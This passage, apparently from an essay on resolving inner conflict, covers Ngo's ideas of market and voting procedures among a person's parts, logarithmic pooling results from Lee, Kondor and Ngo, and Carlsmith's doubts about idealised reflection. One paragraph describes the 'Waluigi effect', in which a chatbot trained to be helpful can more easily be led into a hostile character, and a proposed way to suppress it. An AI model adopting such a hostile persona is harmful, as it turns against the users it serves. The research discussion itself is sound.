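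Larger minds need more than one procedure. Ngo suggests that parts could make predictions by betting against one another in a market. They could choose actions by bidding for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. A part that exaggerated its plan's value would then overpay. They could vote on what is worth pursuing, with each part's first choice winning with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

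If Lena's two sides have half the votes each, each could ask for all ten hours and leave the result to chance. But if the first few hours are worth more to each side than the last few, both do better by voting for an even split. Ngo says one drawback is that parts can win concessions by starting from extreme positions. He calls the whole theory vague and tentative.

One commenter objected that an efficient merger, in which neither side could gain without the other losing, always maximises some weighted sum. This is correct if the agents can use lotteries. An even split of Lena's hours maximises the sum if we double the weight on free time, so that an hour of it counts as much as an hour on the thesis. But the sum is then 2*x* + 2(10 − *x*), which is 20 for every split, so maximising it gives no reason to choose the even one. The commenter expected that in realistic cases, where extra cake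 or hours are worth less and less, the right weights would give a single answer.

Another commenter thought the cake example was unfair to weighted sums, because if Alice really values every slice equally, she should accept a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much cake. The merged agent could then give all the cake to whoever was easier to supply, and both would gain on average.

Ngo agreed that this works in an ideal case, but argued that it fails when people can't trust each other. Alice and Bob could each gain by lying about how hard it was to provide them with cake, and whichever of them found out they would get none would have a strong reason to break the deal.

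How much Ngo's problem of trust matters within one person depends on what that person's parts are like. A habit of reaching for the phone can't lie about its downsides or break an agreement that turned out badly. If Eby is right that parts are learned rules, the problem mostly disappears and a weighted sum may be good enough. If parts can hide their fears and resist being overruled, as Ngo's advice on listening assumes, a procedure that rewards honesty is more useful than a formula. Neither Ngo nor the commenters cited any experiment showing that parts deceive one another.

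### When pooling helps everyone

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove results about when agents gain by combining. As in active inference, they describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, and assume it favours the outcomes it considers likely. Its satisfaction with an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it.

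They combine agents by logarithmic pooling. For two agents, the pooled probability of an outcome *o* is

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*b* × *P*₂(*o*)^(1 − *b*) / *Z*,

where *b* is the first agent's weight and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, this means multiplying the two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling. It resembles the product rule for Lena's hours, but it multiplies the agents' probabilities for each outcome separately, not their overall gains. An agent gains by joining if its average satisfaction is higher when the pool determines what happens than when it acts alone.

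Two agents with different probabilities can't both gain from pooling them if there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose Lena can work or rest this evening, and one part of her gives 60% to working while another gives 90%. With equal weights, the pool gives 79% to working. Both parts favour work, so the first gains because 79% is more than its own 60%, and the second loses because 79% is less than its own 90%. The pooled probability always lies between the two agents' probabilities, so it can't be higher than both. If one part favoured work and the other favoured rest, both would lose.

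A third outcome makes it possible for both to gain:

| Outcome | First part | Second part | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with a friend | 89% | 89% | 93.4% |
| Work on the thesis | 10% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Watch television | 1% | 10% | 3.3% |

Both parts prefer the walk. Each strongly disfavours the other's second choice, so the pool moves probability from those two outcomes to the walk. Each part's average satisfaction rises from −0.380 to −0.338. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, there are groups in which every member gains.

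Ordinary averaging gives the walk 89% and the other two outcomes 5.5% each, and each part's satisfaction falls to −0.484. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help some members without hurting others, because it makes the outcome less certain than the members are on average, and the paper's measure of satisfaction penalises this. Averaging is the same as picking one member at random and letting it decide, which is close to the vote Ngo proposed in 2025. By this measure, that vote could help everyone only if the parts first agreed to vote for compromises.

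The gains from pooling depend on the assumption that an agent picks outcomes at random according to its own probabilities, so an agent that prefers the walk still works or watches television some of the time. If the first part of Lena always chose the walk, its satisfaction would be −0.117, which is better than it gets from the pool. In this example, the parts gain because pooling makes them more decisive, so a part that already pursued its favourite outcome every time would gain nothing.

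Other theorems in the paper show the limits of this result. For some groups of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Lena might benefit from joining a busy laboratory even if the part of her that wants sleep does not.

If every outcome has a nonzero probability, one can also split an agent into any number of different subagents that, when pooled, produce exactly the same behaviour. We therefore can't tell from Lena's choices which parts she has, and Wentworth's veto committees have the same problem. Lee and colleagues say that their components need not match any identifiable persona or circuit inside an AI model, and their theorems are no better evidence that such components exist in a brain.

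They also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a chatbot to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. They prove that if the chatbot's overall behaviour may change only slightly and the other helpful components keep their weight, a hostile component must gain weight to offset a large enough increase in a helpful one. Their remedy is to bring out the hostile component deliberately and then suppress it, which they prove reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the helpful component alone.

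Ngo's advice for people also begins with bringing out the unwanted part, but the next step is to try to find out what it is afraid of. The theorem doesn't count against this approach, because the only alternative it compares with suppression is reinforcing the good component.

### Who does the reflecting?

Both Yudkowsky's proposal and the techniques for resolving inner conflict rely on a person's values improving as she reflects. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined this idea in 2021, was drawn to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he found serious problems with it. A person's goals aren't written down somewhere in her brain, so reflection can't just correct her mistakes about how to reach them and leave the goals alone. It has to create a consistent set of values out of a jumble, which leaves no independent way to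 tell whether it went well.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her idealised self have read it? She now regards the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had given her an insight. The order of reflection could also matter. If another book would make her a committed altruist whom the novel could never convert, her final values might depend on which book she read first.

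Yudkowsky accepts that starting the extrapolation differently may lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind as long as the result is a good world to live in. That may be enough for someone designing an AI, but it doesn't help Lena decide which of several possible sets of values should be hers.

Reflection could also take a person too far. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around. This being can't explain their appeal, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has become an alien. Yudkowsky's rule about distance offers some protection, because it would give little weight to a positive instruction that nobody alive today could understand.

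Another danger is that one part controls the reflection. Ngo describes explicit reasoning as a lever that emotional parts pull whenever they think it will help them win. If he is right, thinking for longer may just give the most articulate part more time to make its case. Salamon feared that something like this had happened to Bob before his second burnout. One safeguard is to let each part lead the reflection in turn and trust a conclusion more if they all reach it. A commenter on Ngo's theory compared good self-therapy to cutting a cake and letting someone else choose a slice, because the part that runs the session can make offers but can't force the others to accept.

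Self-integration is a good model for correcting fears and misunderstandings, but a weaker one for choosing values, because all of a person's parts could agree on something cruel.

Some drives may also deserve no weight. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. If her sadism counts as a party to a bargain, the product rule gives it a share, because the product is zero if any party gains nothing. Under Armstrong's method, her wish not to be sadistic could reduce the weight of her sadism without necessarily removing it. He has also suggested removing people's wishes to harm others before combining the values of different people, but his method for a single person doesn't include this step, so it would still produce evil values for an evil person.

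Ngo would ask what the sadism is for. If it comes from Harriet's fear that her colleague will outshine her, it may fade along with the fear, and she won't need to exclude it. If it remains, she has to make a moral judgment that no rule for combining drives can make for her, because every such rule starts from a list of the parties that count. Harriet can make that judgment because she already rejects the desire. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone content to be cruel might still be cruel after any amount of reflection. He concludes that people can't rely on their idealised selves to settle what to value, because they first have to decide which of those selves to trust.
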